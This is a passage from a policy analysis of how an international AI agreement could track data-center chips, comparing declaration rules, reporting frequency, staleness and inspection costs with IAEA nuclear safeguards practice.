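Each of the three rules assigns the Sydney chips to a different country. A territorial rule is practical because the declaring government can send its own officials to the building and admit international inspectors. But China's declaration would then leave out more than 100,000 chips on which a Chinese company can train AI models, which would be a serious gap if the agreement were meant to compare what each country's developers could do.

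A control rule based on use would formally close the gap, but China would then depend on Tencent for information, and Tencent would depend on Datasection or Oracle. China also could not let inspectors into a data center in Sydney without Australia's agreement. The user's contract may guarantee an amount of computing power without specifying which chips provide it, so it would be difficult to report a particular set of chips.

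Ownership is a particularly weak test because companies can rent chips instead of buying them. American export rules stop Chinese companies from buying Nvidia's Blackwell chips for use in China, but permit them to rent such chips in other countries. Tencent's contracts to rent chips abroad are a lawful response to these rules. An AI agreement that counted only the chips a country's companies owned would give those companies another reason to rent.

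The model comprehensive safeguards agreement covers peaceful nuclear activities on a state's territory, under its jurisdiction or under its control anywhere. One state may control activities on another's territory, but this overlap causes little trouble because a reactor's fuel, operator and regulator are nearly always in the same country, and when material crosses a border, the two states record the transfer. By contrast, a foreign company can rent chips in a data center and start using them without any equipment crossing a border.

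### How divided control produces errors

Some chips could be declared twice and so be counted twice in the world total. If Australia declared every chip on its territory while Japan declared every chip its companies owned, both would include Datasection's Sydney chips. Double counting can also happen within one country. Baxtel has entries for the Abilene site under both OpenAI and Lancium, and lists seven more nearby under Crusoe. Anyone adding up the entries would have to work out which ones described the same buildings. A common address or site number would expose most duplicates, but only if companies reported each building separately. If Oracle and OpenAI each gave only a national total, both totals could include the same 400,000 chips without any sign of the overlap.

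Omission is more harmful because no conflicting report draws attention to it. The owner of a colocation building may believe the tenants report their own chips, while the tenants believe the owner reports the whole site. A reporting threshold can also cause omissions, even when everyone understands the rules. Suppose the threshold is 10 MW and ten tenants each use 3 MW in one building. Together they use 30 MW, enough for about 21,000 H100s, but if the duty falls on each tenant separately, none of them has to report.

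Divided control can also put the duty to declare on a company that lacks the facts. At Abilene, Lancium or Blue Owl could meet a legal deadline by estimating the number of chips from the power supply or by copying a number from Oracle. Neither could confirm that number without access to Oracle's records or equipment. The national authority would receive a complete form and might not realize that the company filing it had not counted the chips.

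### Would a single duty on the site operator be enough?

AI law could copy the nuclear license and make one site operator responsible, however many investors and customers a data center has. That operator would report the chips at the site, so the authority would not need to decide whether Oracle, a bank or a customer owned them.

This works only if the law defines the operator precisely. A suitable definition is the company whose staff or contractors install, replace and remove the computers. That company needs an inventory for its own maintenance, so it should know how many chips there are and where. At Abilene, Oracle would be the operator, and Microsoft would report the two buildings next door once it had installed its computers. Datasection would report its chips in Osaka to Japan and those in Sydney to Australia. Hyperscale operators would report both the buildings they own and the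 halls they lease. Oracle would also report the chips its customers supplied to it, since it manages them.

In these cases, requiring only the operator to declare the site would prevent most double declarations and give the task to a company with the necessary records. A territorial rule suits this duty well because the operator would report to the government that can enter the building, fine the operator, or suspend its permission to run the site.

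Colocation buildings are harder because, if tenants install their own computers, the definition makes each of them an operator, and the ten tenants with 3 MW each would still fall below a 10 MW threshold. Making the building's owner responsible instead would produce a single report, but the owner would have to rely on the tenants' figures. It would be better to apply the threshold to the whole building, with the owner reporting each tenant's name and power use and the tenants reporting their chips. This requires more than one declarant, but it gives the authority two records to compare, much as nuclear authorities compare shippers' and receivers' figures. The tenants' contracts may restrict what the owner can disclose, so the reporting duty would need to override them.

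A reporting duty is also weaker than a license. Nuclear authorities approve the operator before fuel arrives, but a company with a new duty to report might never come forward, and the authority would then have to find it through building permits, electricity connections or chip sales. Governments could require registration before a large data center receives power or chips, and again whenever the operator changes. That would keep the most useful part of the nuclear license without requiring full approval of every site.

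The operator would still have limited knowledge of how customers use the chips. Oracle knows that OpenAI is its customer at Abilene, but it may not know what each training run is for. Datasection contracts with Tencent through a third party, and a longer chain of resellers could hide the final user completely. Requiring cloud companies to verify their customers' identities would help establish who the users are, but only the AI developer could reliably describe the work. Governments would mainly need the operator's chip count and the data center's address to enforce a limit on the number of chips in each country, but to enforce a limit on training particular AI models, they would also need reports from the developers that train them.

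## How often the declared facts change

A state's declaration can be wrong within a few months even if the operator counted its chips correctly. This happens when a site opens or closes, its owner sells it, its tenant changes, it expands, or someone moves or replaces the chips. Nuclear facilities go through most of these changes too, but usually more slowly. The exception is their fuel, which the IAEA covers with a separate and faster set of reports.

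### Openings and closures

The world's reactor fleet changes slowly. *Safeguarding a Nuclear Energy "Boom"* (Findlay, 2025) cites industry analyst Mycle Schneider's count of 99 reactor start-ups and 105 closures worldwide from 2002 to 2023. That is about ten changes a year among some 420 reactors, or 0.024 per reactor per year. Start-ups and closures nearly cancel out, so comparing only the totals would miss most of the changes.

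Schneider's total nevertheless fell from 438 to 407 over the same period. Most of the gap is probably due to his excluding reactors that have stood idle for years without a final decision to close, many of them in Japan. Closures can also be reversed. The Palisades plant in Michigan shut down in 2022, and its regulator allowed it to return to operating status in 2025. These changes matter less for safeguards than they seem to, because an idle or closed reactor stays on the IAEA's list as long as its fuel is on site.

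The IAEA's own list is just as stable. It grew from 1,314 facilities and LOF areas in 2018 to 1,353 in 2022, according to the IAEA, and 1,367 in 2023, a net increase of 0.8% a year.

New reactors also take so long to build that the IAEA has years to prepare for them. The first new reactor at Vogtle in Georgia began construction in 2013 and started commercial operation in 2023. The project was seven years late, which is longer than most data centers take to build.

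Hyperscale operators had 992 large data centers at the end of 2023, according to Synergy Research Group's *Hyperscale Data Centers Hit the Thousand Mark* (2024). They opened 137 more in 2024, according to TelecomTV's *Hyperscale datacentres top 1,100*, which uses Synergy's data. The total at the end of 2024 was 1,136, seven more than the sum of those two figures, so Synergy must also have revised its list.

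Growth was faster in 2025. Synergy Research Group's *The World's Total Data Center Capacity is Shifting Rapidly to Hyperscale Operators* (2025) puts the total at 1,189 by the end of March, and its *Hyperscale Spending Spree is Driving Dramatic Growth in Data Center Capacity* (2025) puts it at 1,297 by the end of September. The total ended the year at 1,360, up 20%. Some of this increase may be due to Synergy raising the number of companies it follows from 19 to 21. The true growth rate for sites is probably between 13% and 20% a year, which is still at least 16 times the IAEA's.

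Computing capacity grows faster than the number of sites. Synergy Research Group's *US Rises Again as Synergy Updates Its Ranking of Hyperscale Data Center* (2026) reports that hyperscale capacity grew by 36% worldwide in a year and by 71% in Texas. At that worldwide rate, capacity doubles in about two and a quarter years. In early 2024, Synergy found that the most recent doubling had taken four years, so the facts to declare are changing faster than when governments first began to discuss AI agreements.

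Some AI sites open within months. In 2024 xAI said that it had installed 100,000 H100 chips in a disused factory in Memphis in 122 days and doubled the number in another 92. An authority that received a list of sites once a year could have found no entry for the factory in one year's list and a cluster of 200,000 chips in the next. Most large campuses take longer because the developer must put up new buildings and wait for an electricity connection. At Abilene, construction began in 2024 and the first buildings were running in 2025.

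Synergy does not publish the number of closures. Closures are probably rare among large sites at present, because operators are short of power and space. They are likely much more common among small server rooms, as companies move their work to the cloud.

### Sales and new tenants

A buyer cannot take over an American reactor until the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) consents to the license transfer. The energy company Exelon applied in February 2021 to separate its power plants into a new company, Constellation. The NRC consented that November, and the split took effect in February 2022. Vistra, another energy company, agreed in March 2023 to buy Energy Harbor and its four reactors. The NRC consented that September, and Vistra completed the purchase in March 2024. In both cases the regulator knew about the new owner for most of a year before the change.

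Constellation had 21 reactors when it separated from Exelon, and in 2023 it bought a 44% share of the two at the South Texas Project. Together with the transfer of Energy Harbor's four, these deals affected 27 of about 94 American reactors between 2021 and 2025, or 0.06 transfers per reactor per year. Other, smaller transfers make the true rate a little higher. The separation from Exelon accounts for 21 of the 27, and the same staff continued to run those plants afterward. Without it, the rate would be little more than 0.01.

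Data centers are sold without any such approval, although competition authorities and reviewers of foreign investment examine some of the larger deals. In October 2025 a consortium that includes BlackRock, Nvidia, Microsoft and the Abu Dhabi fund MGX agreed to pay about $40 billion for Aligned Data Centers, which had about 50 campuses in operation or planned. The seller, Macquarie, had first invested in Aligned in 2018. Macquarie had held AirTrunk, an Australian data center company, for only about four and a half years when it agreed in 2024 to sell it to the American investment firm Blackstone and a Canadian pension fund.

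Holding periods of seven and four and a half years correspond to 0.14 and 0.22 sales per building per year. Two cases are weak evidence, and both concern an investor that buys companies to sell them later. Hyperscale operators seldom sell the data centers they build for themselves, so the rate for those buildings should be much lower. Those buildings also account for a growing share of world capacity. Between March and December 2025, hyperscale operators' share of world capacity rose from 44% to 48%, and the portion of their capacity in their own buildings rose from "over half" to almost 60%.

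How often tenants change depends on the length of their contracts. Oracle's lease at Abilene runs for 15 years, so if tenants usually stayed for the full term, about 0.07 tenants per building would change each year. Tencent's contract to use Oracle's chips in Southeast Asia lasts five years, which gives a rate of 0.2. Customers who rent a few racks in a colocation building often sign for about three years, which gives a rate of about 0.33.

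These are rates for one tenant. A building with 30 tenants on three-year contracts would have about ten changes a year if none of them renewed. Its list of tenants would nearly always contain some error, though most of the names would be right. Cloud customers who rent by the hour come and go too quickly to list. Nuclear declarations don't have this problem because nobody rents part of a reactor.

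A data center's tenant can change even before construction begins. Microsoft took over the planned expansion at Abilene after OpenAI declined it, so a declaration of future sites would have needed an update to name the new user.

### Expansions

Reactors expand mainly through uprates, where the operator gets permission to run an existing reactor at higher power. The NRC has approved more than 160 uprates since the 1970s, or roughly 0.03 per reactor per year. A larger alteration can change what inspectors need to do, so the authority learns of it early. Under the US rule reproduced on FindLaw, an operator must report modifications of the types listed in its license at least 180 days before starting work. It reports other relevant modifications afterwards, with its next report of a change in nuclear material.

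A data center campus under construction changes much more often. In April 2026 four of the eight buildings at Abilene were operating, and by September the developer had delivered six. If it delivered the two additional buildings separately, that is between four and five changes a year. Once all eight are complete, the campus may stay the same size for years.

Synergy's figures do not show how common expansion is at finished sites. Average capacity per site is rising, but new sites are larger than old ones, which could explain the whole increase. Operators can also add chips to buildings with spare room without visible construction.

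### Moved and replaced chips

Companies disagree about how long an AI chip remains useful. They spread the cost of equipment over the years they expect to use it, and several of the largest hyperscale operators assume five to six years for their servers. In 2025 Amazon cut the assumed life of some servers from six years to five, citing the pace of AI development, while Meta raised its figure to five and a half.

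The investor Michael Burry argued in November 2025 that AI chips stay useful for only two to three years, and that the large operators were therefore overstating their profits. Nvidia's finance chief replied that customers were still running A100 chips, a model from 2020, at full utilization. Burry's argument depends partly on Nvidia's rapid release of better chips, which lowers what customers will pay for old ones. But a chip that earns less may still earn more than its electricity costs, especially if the operator gives it easier work.

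When a chip is removed matters more for declarations than how it is accounted for. A six-year life means about 0.17 replacements per chip per year, and a two-year life means 0.5. Burry could be right about prices even if most chips stay where they are. But an operator that cannot get more electricity may remove working chips early to replace them with ones that do more with the same power.

Chips also fail. During 54 days of training its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, Meta recorded roughly 200 interruptions caused by faults in the chips or their memory. If every fault had led to a replacement, about 8% of the chips would change in a year. At that rate, a site with 10,000 chips would replace about two a day, and a list of their serial numbers would need constant correction. A declaration giving only the number and model of the chips would stay correct, because each replacement is the same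 model.

The fuel in a reactor changes even faster. Operators typically stop a large reactor every 18 to 24 months and replace about a third of its fuel. Refueling hardly affects the annual declaration of sites, because the state reports fuel separately in the material accounts. Used fuel tends to stay in a pond or store at the plant for many years, whereas a company that retires AI chips can sell them through a broker to a buyer anywhere export rules allow.

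Resale can remove working chips from the declarations, because a large site may sell to many small buyers. Suppose a company sells 100 old chips to each of 100 buyers. If the declaration threshold is 700 chips, none of the buyers has to report them. The seller should therefore declare where its retired chips went, as a nuclear plant does in its accounts when it ships fuel. Chips can also change destination before anyone installs them, so an authority can't rely on the original order to locate them. In 2024, Musk redirected 12,000 H100s meant for Tesla to his social network, X, because Tesla had nowhere ready to put them.

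### When nuclear declarations fall due

The Additional Protocol, reprinted in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026), sets separate deadlines for declaring different facts. The next table lists these with the deadlines for nuclear material and new facilities.

| Information | When the state must send it |
|---|---|
| First declaration under the protocol | Within 180 days of its entry into force |
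| Changes to sites, mines, research, makers of listed items and ten-year plans | By May 15, for the previous calendar year |
| Exports of specified equipment | Within 60 days of the end of each quarter |
| Confirmation of an import | Within 60 days of a request from the IAEA |
| Further processing of certain wastes | 180 days beforehand |
| Changes in the stock of nuclear material | Within 30 days of the end of the month |
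| A new facility | As soon as the state decides to build it |

A state must report even when it has nothing new to declare. If the annual information is unchanged, the state says so, and the US Department of Energy (2021) notes that a quarter without exports requires a "null" declaration. The same rule is sensible for AI data centers, because without it an authority could not tell an unchanged site from one whose operator had forgotten to report.

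National authorities need part of the reporting period to compile the reports they receive. Under the NRC's *§ 110.54 Reporting requirements*, American exporters must report each quarter's shipments by the 15th of the following month, which leaves the government about 45 days before its own deadline. An AI authority that had to reconcile reports from an operator, a building owner and several tenants would probably need at least as long.

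The annual deadline allows information to be much older. A declaration that arrives on May 15, 2027 describes calendar year 2026. By the day before the next one arrives, its facts are 16 and a half months old. If the same calendar applied to AI, a state could wait until May 2027 to declare a data center that opened in January 2026, unless another rule required earlier notice.

The rule on when a state must report a new nuclear facility is in the Subsidiary Arrangements, the detailed technical documents that accompany a safeguards agreement. As the Carnegie Endowment (2009) explains, the 1976 version of Code 3.1 in these documents normally required a state to report a new facility at least 180 days before nuclear material first arrived. The IAEA found that this left too little time to prepare, and in the early 1990s it changed the code so that states must report as soon as they decide to build.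 Draft UK government regulations would treat major changes of use in a similar way. An operator would have to notify the regulator as soon as it decides to repurpose a facility, then send the final design 200 days before the change begins.

Iran disputes that it still has this duty. It accepted the modified code through an exchange of letters with the IAEA in February 2003, soon after the discovery of its enrichment plant at Natanz. In a document circulated by the IAEA, Iran says that it stopped applying the code in February 2021 and describes the code as a voluntary measure. The IAEA's board calls the code "a legal obligation for Iran" (IAEA, 2025). An exchange of letters made it easy to strengthen the rule without a new treaty, but Iran has used the code's separate status to argue that it can stop applying it.

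Early notice would help more with AI sites than annual reports would, although the old 180-day rule is too long for the fastest of them. Under that rule, xAI would have had to give notice about two months before it began work in Memphis. Notice when a company decides to build would fit better, and most projects are public by then. Synergy Research Group already knew of 915 future hyperscale data centers in August 2026. Its *Synergy Reports that U.S. Data Center Capacity Will Continue to Balloon* (2026) counted almost 1,500 future large data centers of all kinds, nearly half of them in the United States, where 74 companies were expanding.

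The drawback of declaring planned sites is that plans change. Synergy's list of future hyperscale sites grew from about 500 in early 2025 to almost 800 a year later and then to 915, and the Abilene expansion changed users before construction. The declaration would have about two thirds as many future sites as existing ones. For reactors the ratio is roughly one seventh, with about 60 under construction and a little over 400 in operation.

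### How much of a declaration is out of date

A short formula combines the rate of change with the reporting calendar. Let λ be the average number of changes per entry per year, *T* the number of years between reports, and *L* the time from the end of the period a report covers until the report arrives (the reporting lag). If changes happen at random, independently and at a constant rate, the chance that an entry has changed after *a* years is 1 − e^(−λ*a*).

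A report's information is already *L* years old when it arrives and *L* + *T* years old when the next report replaces it. Averaging the chance of a change over that period gives:

- average share of entries out of date = 1 − e^(−λ*L*) × (1 − e^(−λ*T*)) ÷ (λ*T*)

For an annual declaration on the Additional Protocol's calendar, *T* is 1 and *L* is 4.5 months, or 0.375. For quarterly reports with a 60-day deadline, *T* is 0.25 and *L* is about 0.164. The λ values here are illustrative:

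| Changes per entry per year (λ) | Annual reports | Quarterly reports |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 8% | 3% |
| 1 | 57% | 25% |

When λ is small, the result is close to λ times the average age of the information. That age is 10.5 months for annual reports and 3.5 months for quarterly ones, so moving from annual to quarterly reports removes about two thirds of the errors. Of the 7-month reduction, 2.5 months come from the shorter lag and 4.5 from the shorter interval between reports.

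The next table applies the formula to the rates estimated above. The nuclear rates are for reactors, and the ones for sales and expansions cover only the United States.

| Kind of change | Reactors (λ) | AI or hyperscale sites (λ) | AI entries out of date, annual reports | AI entries out of date, quarterly reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening | 0.01 | 0.13–0.18 | 11–14% | 4–5% |
| Sale of an investor-owned building | 0.06 | 0.14–0.22 | 11–17% | 4–6% |
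| Change of a single tenant | None | 0.07–0.33 | 6–25% | 2–9% |
| Expansion | 0.03 | About 4 during construction | 95% | 67% |
| Replacement of chips | Fuel has separate accounts | 0.17–0.5 | 14–35% | 5–13% |

A new site does not make any existing entry wrong, but it is missing from the list. If the number of sites grows steadily at the rate λ, the formula gives the share of current sites that the latest declaration omits. The same applies to capacity. At 36% growth a year, an annual declaration would omit 23% of the world's hyperscale capacity on average, and a quarterly one about 8%. In Texas, where growth is 71% a year, an annual declaration would omit 37%.

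An entry with more details goes out of date sooner, because the rates of independent changes add up. A reactor's rates for closure, sale and expansion total about 0.1 changes a year, so 8% of reactor entries would be out of date on average. A finished, rented AI building that is sold every seven years, gets a new tenant every 15 and gets new chips every five has 0.41 changes a year. About 30% of such entries would be out of date under annual reporting, or 11% under quarterly reporting.

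Real changes are less random than the formula assumes. Operators replace chips in planned batches, but this makes little difference to the average error. If every hall received new chips exactly every five years, an annual declaration would be wrong for about 17% of halls, compared with 16% if replacement were random. Sales of whole companies matter more. The Aligned deal covers some 50 campuses, so a list that had been accurate for years could have the wrong owner for dozens of them within a day. The assumption of randomness fails completely if a government or company deliberately moves chips just after reporting them.

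### Which changes matter to an agreement

The formula counts a new owner and a missing cluster of chips as one error each, although the missing chips matter far more. In July 2025, CoreWeave agreed to buy Core Scientific, which already rented data centers to it, but Core Scientific's shareholders rejected the deal in October. If they had accepted, the buildings would have had a new owner, but CoreWeave's chips would have stayed in the same racks doing the same work. Leaving the owner's name out of the rented building's entry above would reduce the share out of date from 30% to 21% without losing any information about computing.

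A sale matters if it changes who must report or which state must declare. Under a control rule based on ownership, the sale of AirTrunk would have moved its Australian data centers from Australia's declaration to those of the United States and Canada, even though no chips moved. Under a territorial rule, Australia would continue to declare them. The authority would still need the new owner's name to contact it, but learning it a few months late would do little harm.

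New tenants matter if the agreement restricts what developers may train, since the same chips could pass from a company serving a finished model to one training a new model. They matter much less if the agreement only limits the number of chips in each country. Expansions matter in both cases because they add computing capacity. One new building at Abilene, with about 50,000 chips, changes the total more than errors at dozens of small sites would.

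Chip transfers affect an agreement most directly. If a company moves 50,000 chips between two buildings in one country, the declared national total remains correct, but the entries for both buildings are wrong, and an inspector at the first building will find 50,000 chips missing. If the chips cross a border, both countries' totals are wrong as well. The authority would need transfer records from both the sender and the receiver to tell a legitimate move from a concealed one.

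All states also have to use the same reporting date. If one state counted its chips on December 31 and another on March 31, chips that moved from the first to the second in February would appear in both declarations, while chips that moved the other way would appear in neither. The Additional Protocol avoids this for annual updates by having every state report on the same calendar year. AI declarations would also need an entry for chips in transit on the day of the count, since they would otherwise not be listed under any site.

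## What declarations would cost

Moving from annual to quarterly reports would remove about two thirds of the errors in a declaration of data centers, but companies would have to write, and officials check, four times as many reports. Three parties would pay for this work: the companies that prepare the operator reports, the national authorities that turn them into state declarations, and an international body that inspects some of the sites.

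Nuclear safeguards divide the cost in much the same way. Under the model safeguards agreement, the state and the IAEA each bear their own expenses. The IAEA reimburses a state or company for extraordinary expenses only if the agency requested the work and agreed beforehand to pay. Each government decides how much of its share to pass on to companies. The NRC, for example, recovers most of its budget from fees on the companies it regulates.

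### A simple cost model

For each of the three payers, a rough estimate of the annual cost is:

- annual cost = *N* × (*F* + *U* × *C*) + *V* × *K*

*N* is the number of sites, and *F* is the fixed yearly cost of keeping one site on the list. Each site needs *U* updates a year, and each update costs *C*. Inspectors make *V* visits a year, and each visit costs *K*. Companies also bear part of the cost of visits, because their staff have to escort the inspectors and may have to pause other work.

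| Part of the cost | What makes it grow |
|---|---|
| Number of sites (*N*) | A lower declaration threshold, or growth of the industry |
| Fixed cost per site (*F*) | Divided ownership, because more companies keep records and file reports |
| Updates per year (*U*) | Turnover, or a more frequent reporting calendar |
| Cost per update (*C*) | Divided ownership, because the authority has more reports to reconcile |
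| Visits per year (*V*) | The number of sites, if the inspecting body wants to visit each as often as before |
| Cost per visit (*K*) | Distance, the size of the site, and the number of companies that must grant access |

Declaration costs would rise much more slowly than turnover. Suppose, for illustration, that a company spends €20,000 a year on a site's records and annual report, and €2,000 on each update. Declarations for a reactor with 0.1 changes a year would then cost €20,200 a year. They would cost €20,820 for the finished, rented AI building described earlier, with 0.41 changes a year, and €28,000 for a campus under construction, with four. The campus would cost 39% more to report than the reactor, although its facts change 40 times as often.

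Chip turnover would make declarations expensive if they had to list individual chips. At the failure rate Meta recorded, a site with 10,000 chips would replace about 800 a year. If each replacement required a €2,000 update, the site would spend €1.6 million a year on reporting. No operator would file these updates by hand, because its inventory software could export a new list automatically. The authority would then need software to receive and check the lists. Declaring only the number and model of the chips would avoid this cost.

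Divided ownership can add more to reporting costs than site-level turnover does. If the owner of a colocation building with 30 tenants spends €20,000 a year on reporting and each tenant spends €2,000, the total is €80,000 a year, four times as much as for a building of the same size with one operator. The authority's work also depends on how it compares the 31 reports. Checking each tenant's report against the owner's takes 30 comparisons, while checking every report against every other takes 465. This is another reason to have the building's owner list the tenants.

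### What companies would pay

The US government has estimated the cost of a similar duty. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that companies report every quarter if they were training very large AI models or owned very large computing clusters, or planned to do either within six months. The thresholds were 10^26 operations to train a model and, for a cluster, a capacity of 10^20 operations per second with fast connections between the machines. An H100 can perform roughly 1 to 2 × 10^15 operations per second, depending on how precisely it stores numbers, so a cluster would need about 50,000 to 100,000 H100s to reach the threshold. At 1.4 kW per chip, that is a site of 70 to 140 MW.

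Commerce expected no more than 15 companies to exceed the thresholds and estimated that together they would spend 5,000 hours a year on reporting. For 15 companies, that is about 333 hours each, or two months of one person's work. At $100 an hour, each company would pay about $33,000 and the whole industry $500,000. The estimate included more than counting chips, because companies would also have had to answer questions about their safety tests and how they protected their models from theft. Commerce made the estimate before any company had filed a report, so it could easily be too low, but even ten times as many hours would cost the industry only $5 million.

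The estimate is per company, so multiplying it by the number of sites would probably overstate the total. At $33,000 a year for each of the 1,360 large hyperscale data centers, reporting would cost about $45 million a year, but 21 companies run them all, and one inventory system can serve dozens of buildings. A university with a single cluster would not get that saving. Lowering the threshold would therefore raise the total cost and shift it toward institutions with fewer staff.

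The estimate was never tested, because the proposal depended on an executive order that President Biden had issued in October 2023. President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, before Commerce had issued a final rule. His administration called the order's requirements unnecessarily burdensome, although Commerce estimated that the proposed requirement would take about as much time as two or three full-time employees across all the companies. The administration evidently objected more to the government's role than to the hours of paperwork.

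Companies outside the NRC's licensing system, such as makers of certain listed equipment, report nuclear activities covered by the Additional Protocol to the Commerce Department. If a company's information has not changed, it can certify that instead of completing the forms again. With the same option, a report on a finished data center with one tenant would often require little more than a signature.

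### What national authorities would pay

The United States would need the largest national authority. If the country has about 750 large hyperscale data centers, and we again assume 100 hours of work a year on each, the authority would need 75,000 hours, or about 45 full-time employees. Rented sites would take longer than sites where one company owns both the building and the chips. The authority would also need investigators to look for companies that had not reported, and their workload would not depend on the number that had reported.

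If a government spends too little on this work, the international body has to do some of it. According to the IAEA, some states have still not set up the accounting systems that their safeguards agreements require, and some national authorities lack legal powers, staff, technical skills or independence from the plants they oversee. The Agency has to spend extra money and effort correcting the resulting problems. An agreement that relied entirely on governments to fund their own national authorities could therefore look cheap but make inspections more expensive.

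Shared software can reduce the cost of both nuclear and AI declarations. By the end of 2023, the IAEA had given 124 participants, including Taiwan, a program for preparing Additional Protocol declarations, and 85 of them used it that year. A secure web portal, which 127 participants had joined by June 2025, now also accepts material accounts and design information, according to the IAEA. An AI agreement would benefit even more from a common format, because national authorities would have to combine reports from many companies. If each company counted chips in its own way, officials would first have to work out whether a report of "50,000 racks" meant racks or chips, the same ambiguity as in Crusoe's statement about Abilene.

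### What an international body would pay

The IAEA's accounts give a rough idea of the cost of inspection. In 2023 it spent €162 million from its regular budget and €28 million in voluntary contributions on safeguards, according to the IAEA. This paid for 848 staff, who carried out 3,136 verifications in the field and spent 14,302 days there. With 1,367 facilities and LOF areas on the list, the average costs were:

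- about €139,000 per location
- about €61,000 per verification
- about €13,300 per day in the field

The €61,000 is the whole safeguards budget divided by the number of verifications, not the price of a trip. Much of the budget pays for work away from the facilities, such as analyzing declarations, studying satellite images and testing samples in laboratories. Halving the visits would therefore save less than half the budget. If half the budget depended on the number of visits, for example, it would save a quarter.

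The average cost per location has risen roughly in line with inflation. An IAEA fact sheet hosted by the American Nuclear Society gives figures that match those for 2018: 1,314 locations, 3,011 verifications and a total of €157.5 million, or about €120,000 per location. The average rose 16% over five years, to €139,000. In both years the Agency carried out 2.3 verifications per location.

The next table scales the 2023 figures to two possible lists of data centers. The first is as long as the list of large hyperscale sites, and the second includes many smaller sites. The row in which LOFs cost nothing divides the budget among facilities alone, assuming that facilities made up 55% of the list, as in 2018.

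| | IAEA, 2023 | 1,360 data centers | 10,000 data centers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annual cost at the average per location | €190 million | €189 million | €1.4 billion |
| Annual cost if LOFs cost nothing | €190 million | €345 million | €2.5 billion |
| Staff | 848 | 840 | 6,200 |
| Verifications in the field | 3,136 | 3,120 | 22,900 |
| Days in the field | 14,302 | 14,200 | 105,000 |

Even the largest of these amounts is small compared with what companies are spending on data centers. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to invest about $725 billion in 2026 (Tom's Hardware, 2026, *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*), and Amazon and Alphabet later raised their plans. At $1.12 to the euro, inspecting 1,360 sites would cost about 0.03% of the $725 billion, and inspecting 10,000 would cost about 0.2%, or about 0.4% with the higher estimate per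 facility.

### Why the averages may mislead

The IAEA's average combines sites that need very different amounts of work. Inspectors seldom visit LOFs, but in 2018 they averaged up to 23 days per facility in Japan, compared with about ten per entry on the IAEA's list. Plants that handle nuclear material as powder, liquid or gas take the most effort because inspectors cannot simply count fuel assemblies. Findlay describes preparing safeguards at Japan's plutonium recycling plant as expensive and time-consuming, even though the plant was still not fully operational.

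Data centers may vary just as much. A site where one company owns 50,000 identical chips would be fairly simple to check, while a colocation building with the same number could require permission from dozens of tenants. The cost would also depend on what inspectors had to confirm. Counting chips might take a few days, but confirming what they were computing would take much longer and probably require a permanent presence.

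According to Findlay, the IAEA's regular budget for 2025 contained no money for safeguards under the nuclear-weapon states' voluntary offers. But an AI body would have to spend most of its budget in two of those states, the United States and China. Because it would work in so few countries, it could save on travel by basing inspectors at regional offices near the main groups of sites. The IAEA already has regional safeguards offices in Canada and Japan.

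The IAEA has had decades to make its inspections more efficient. In 2023 it could inspect declared facilities less often in 70 states, counting Taiwan separately, for all or part of the year because of its broader conclusion. It also receives data directly from instruments at 165 facilities, up from 137 in 2018. A new AI body would start without past inspections or installed instruments, so its first years would probably cost more per site than the IAEA's average suggests.

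Annual budgets also don't show the cost of starting from nothing. In mid-2025 the IAEA's safeguards department had about 55,600 pieces of equipment, which had cost more than €259 million. Many of these, such as radiation detectors, are of no use in a data center. An AI body would need tools to read chips' identities and measure their power use. It might also want tools to check what chips are doing, some of which do not yet exist in a form that both a company and a foreign inspector would trust. It would have to pay for research on these tools before its first full inspection, and for replacements later. The IAEA expects that, from the late 2020s, replacing its own equipment will cost more than past levels of funding would cover.

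On the other hand, removing a data center from the list could require less inspection than removing a nuclear plant. Even after a closed plant's fuel has gone, the IAEA continues to apply safeguards until the essential equipment has been removed or disabled. Findlay notes that more than 200 nuclear facilities had permanently stopped operating by March 2023, and that Italy was still decommissioning reactors it had closed decades before. A data center without chips needs only one more check, provided the authority knows where the chips went. The number of sites under inspection would therefore stay closer to the number in use.

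### Money, inspectors and political consent

One could object that finding people who can do the inspections and persuading governments to admit them would be harder than paying for them. If inspecting 10,000 data centers costs less than 1% of what four companies invest in a year, money is unlikely to prevent an agreement.

Inspectors would take time to train. In the year to June 2025, 11 new IAEA inspectors completed the six-month introductory course, and another 11 started it in March. If each inspector spent 80 days a year in the field, 1,360 data centers would require about 180 inspectors and 10,000 would require about 1,300. At two classes of 11 a year, training 180 inspectors would take eight years and training 1,300 would take 59, even if nobody left. An AI inspection body would also compete for engineers with the companies it inspects, which can pay them far more. It would need access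 to working data centers for training, just as the IAEA holds many of its courses at member states' nuclear facilities.

But the IAEA recruits to fit a budget that has been nearly flat for decades, so the size of its classes doesn't show how fast an organization could train inspectors. Findlay reports that the Agency increasingly has to freeze safeguards posts in its regular budget, and it cannot fill them with voluntary contributions or with experts whom governments lend free of charge. In 2025 the regular budget also left about €35 million of other safeguards work unfunded, including €3.2 million for training and €10.3 million for instruments and related services. Even a small budget shortfall can therefore leave an agency short of inspectors.

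Member states impose this restraint. Since the 1980s they have mostly held the IAEA to zero real growth, which means its budget rises only with inflation. In *The Agency's Programme and Budget 2024–2025*, the Director General again proposed zero real growth while describing increasing demands on the Agency. Sometimes the budget has not kept up with prices. Between 2019 and 2023 the regular safeguards budget grew by 12.5% while euro area prices rose by 17.6%, according to Findlay, so it could buy about 4% less in 2023 than in 2019.

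The limits have since become tighter. IAEA's *The Agency's Programme and Budget 2026–2027* describes the 2026 budget as one of zero nominal growth, meaning it does not rise even with inflation. IAEA's *Member States' Contributions towards the Regular Budget for 2026* puts the Agency's total regular budget at €442.1 million, of which safeguards receive about €172.4 million. The draft for 2027 continues the freeze. The G77 (2026), which represents developing countries, called this another reduction of 3.8% a year. If the first year's loss was about the same, the 2027 budget will buy about 7% less than if it had kept pace with inflation. The EU warned that such budgets amount to real cuts and are not sustainable.

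Member states could easily afford to spend more on safeguards. The safeguards component for 2026 averages less than €1 million for each of the roughly 190 states with safeguards agreements, although rich countries pay most of it. They disagree about how to spend the money. Developing countries have long expected spending on technical cooperation, which helps them use nuclear technology, to rise roughly in proportion to spending on safeguards. Safeguards already receive the largest share of the regular budget, which makes an increase harder to argue for.

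Late payments can be as harmful as low budgets. Findlay attributes a recent cash shortage at the IAEA largely to unpaid dues from the United States and China. The Agency recovered after several governments paid what they owed and some paid in advance. For an AI body, the same two would be the most important countries to inspect and probably among the largest contributors. Either could weaken inspections by paying late, without openly refusing to admit inspectors.

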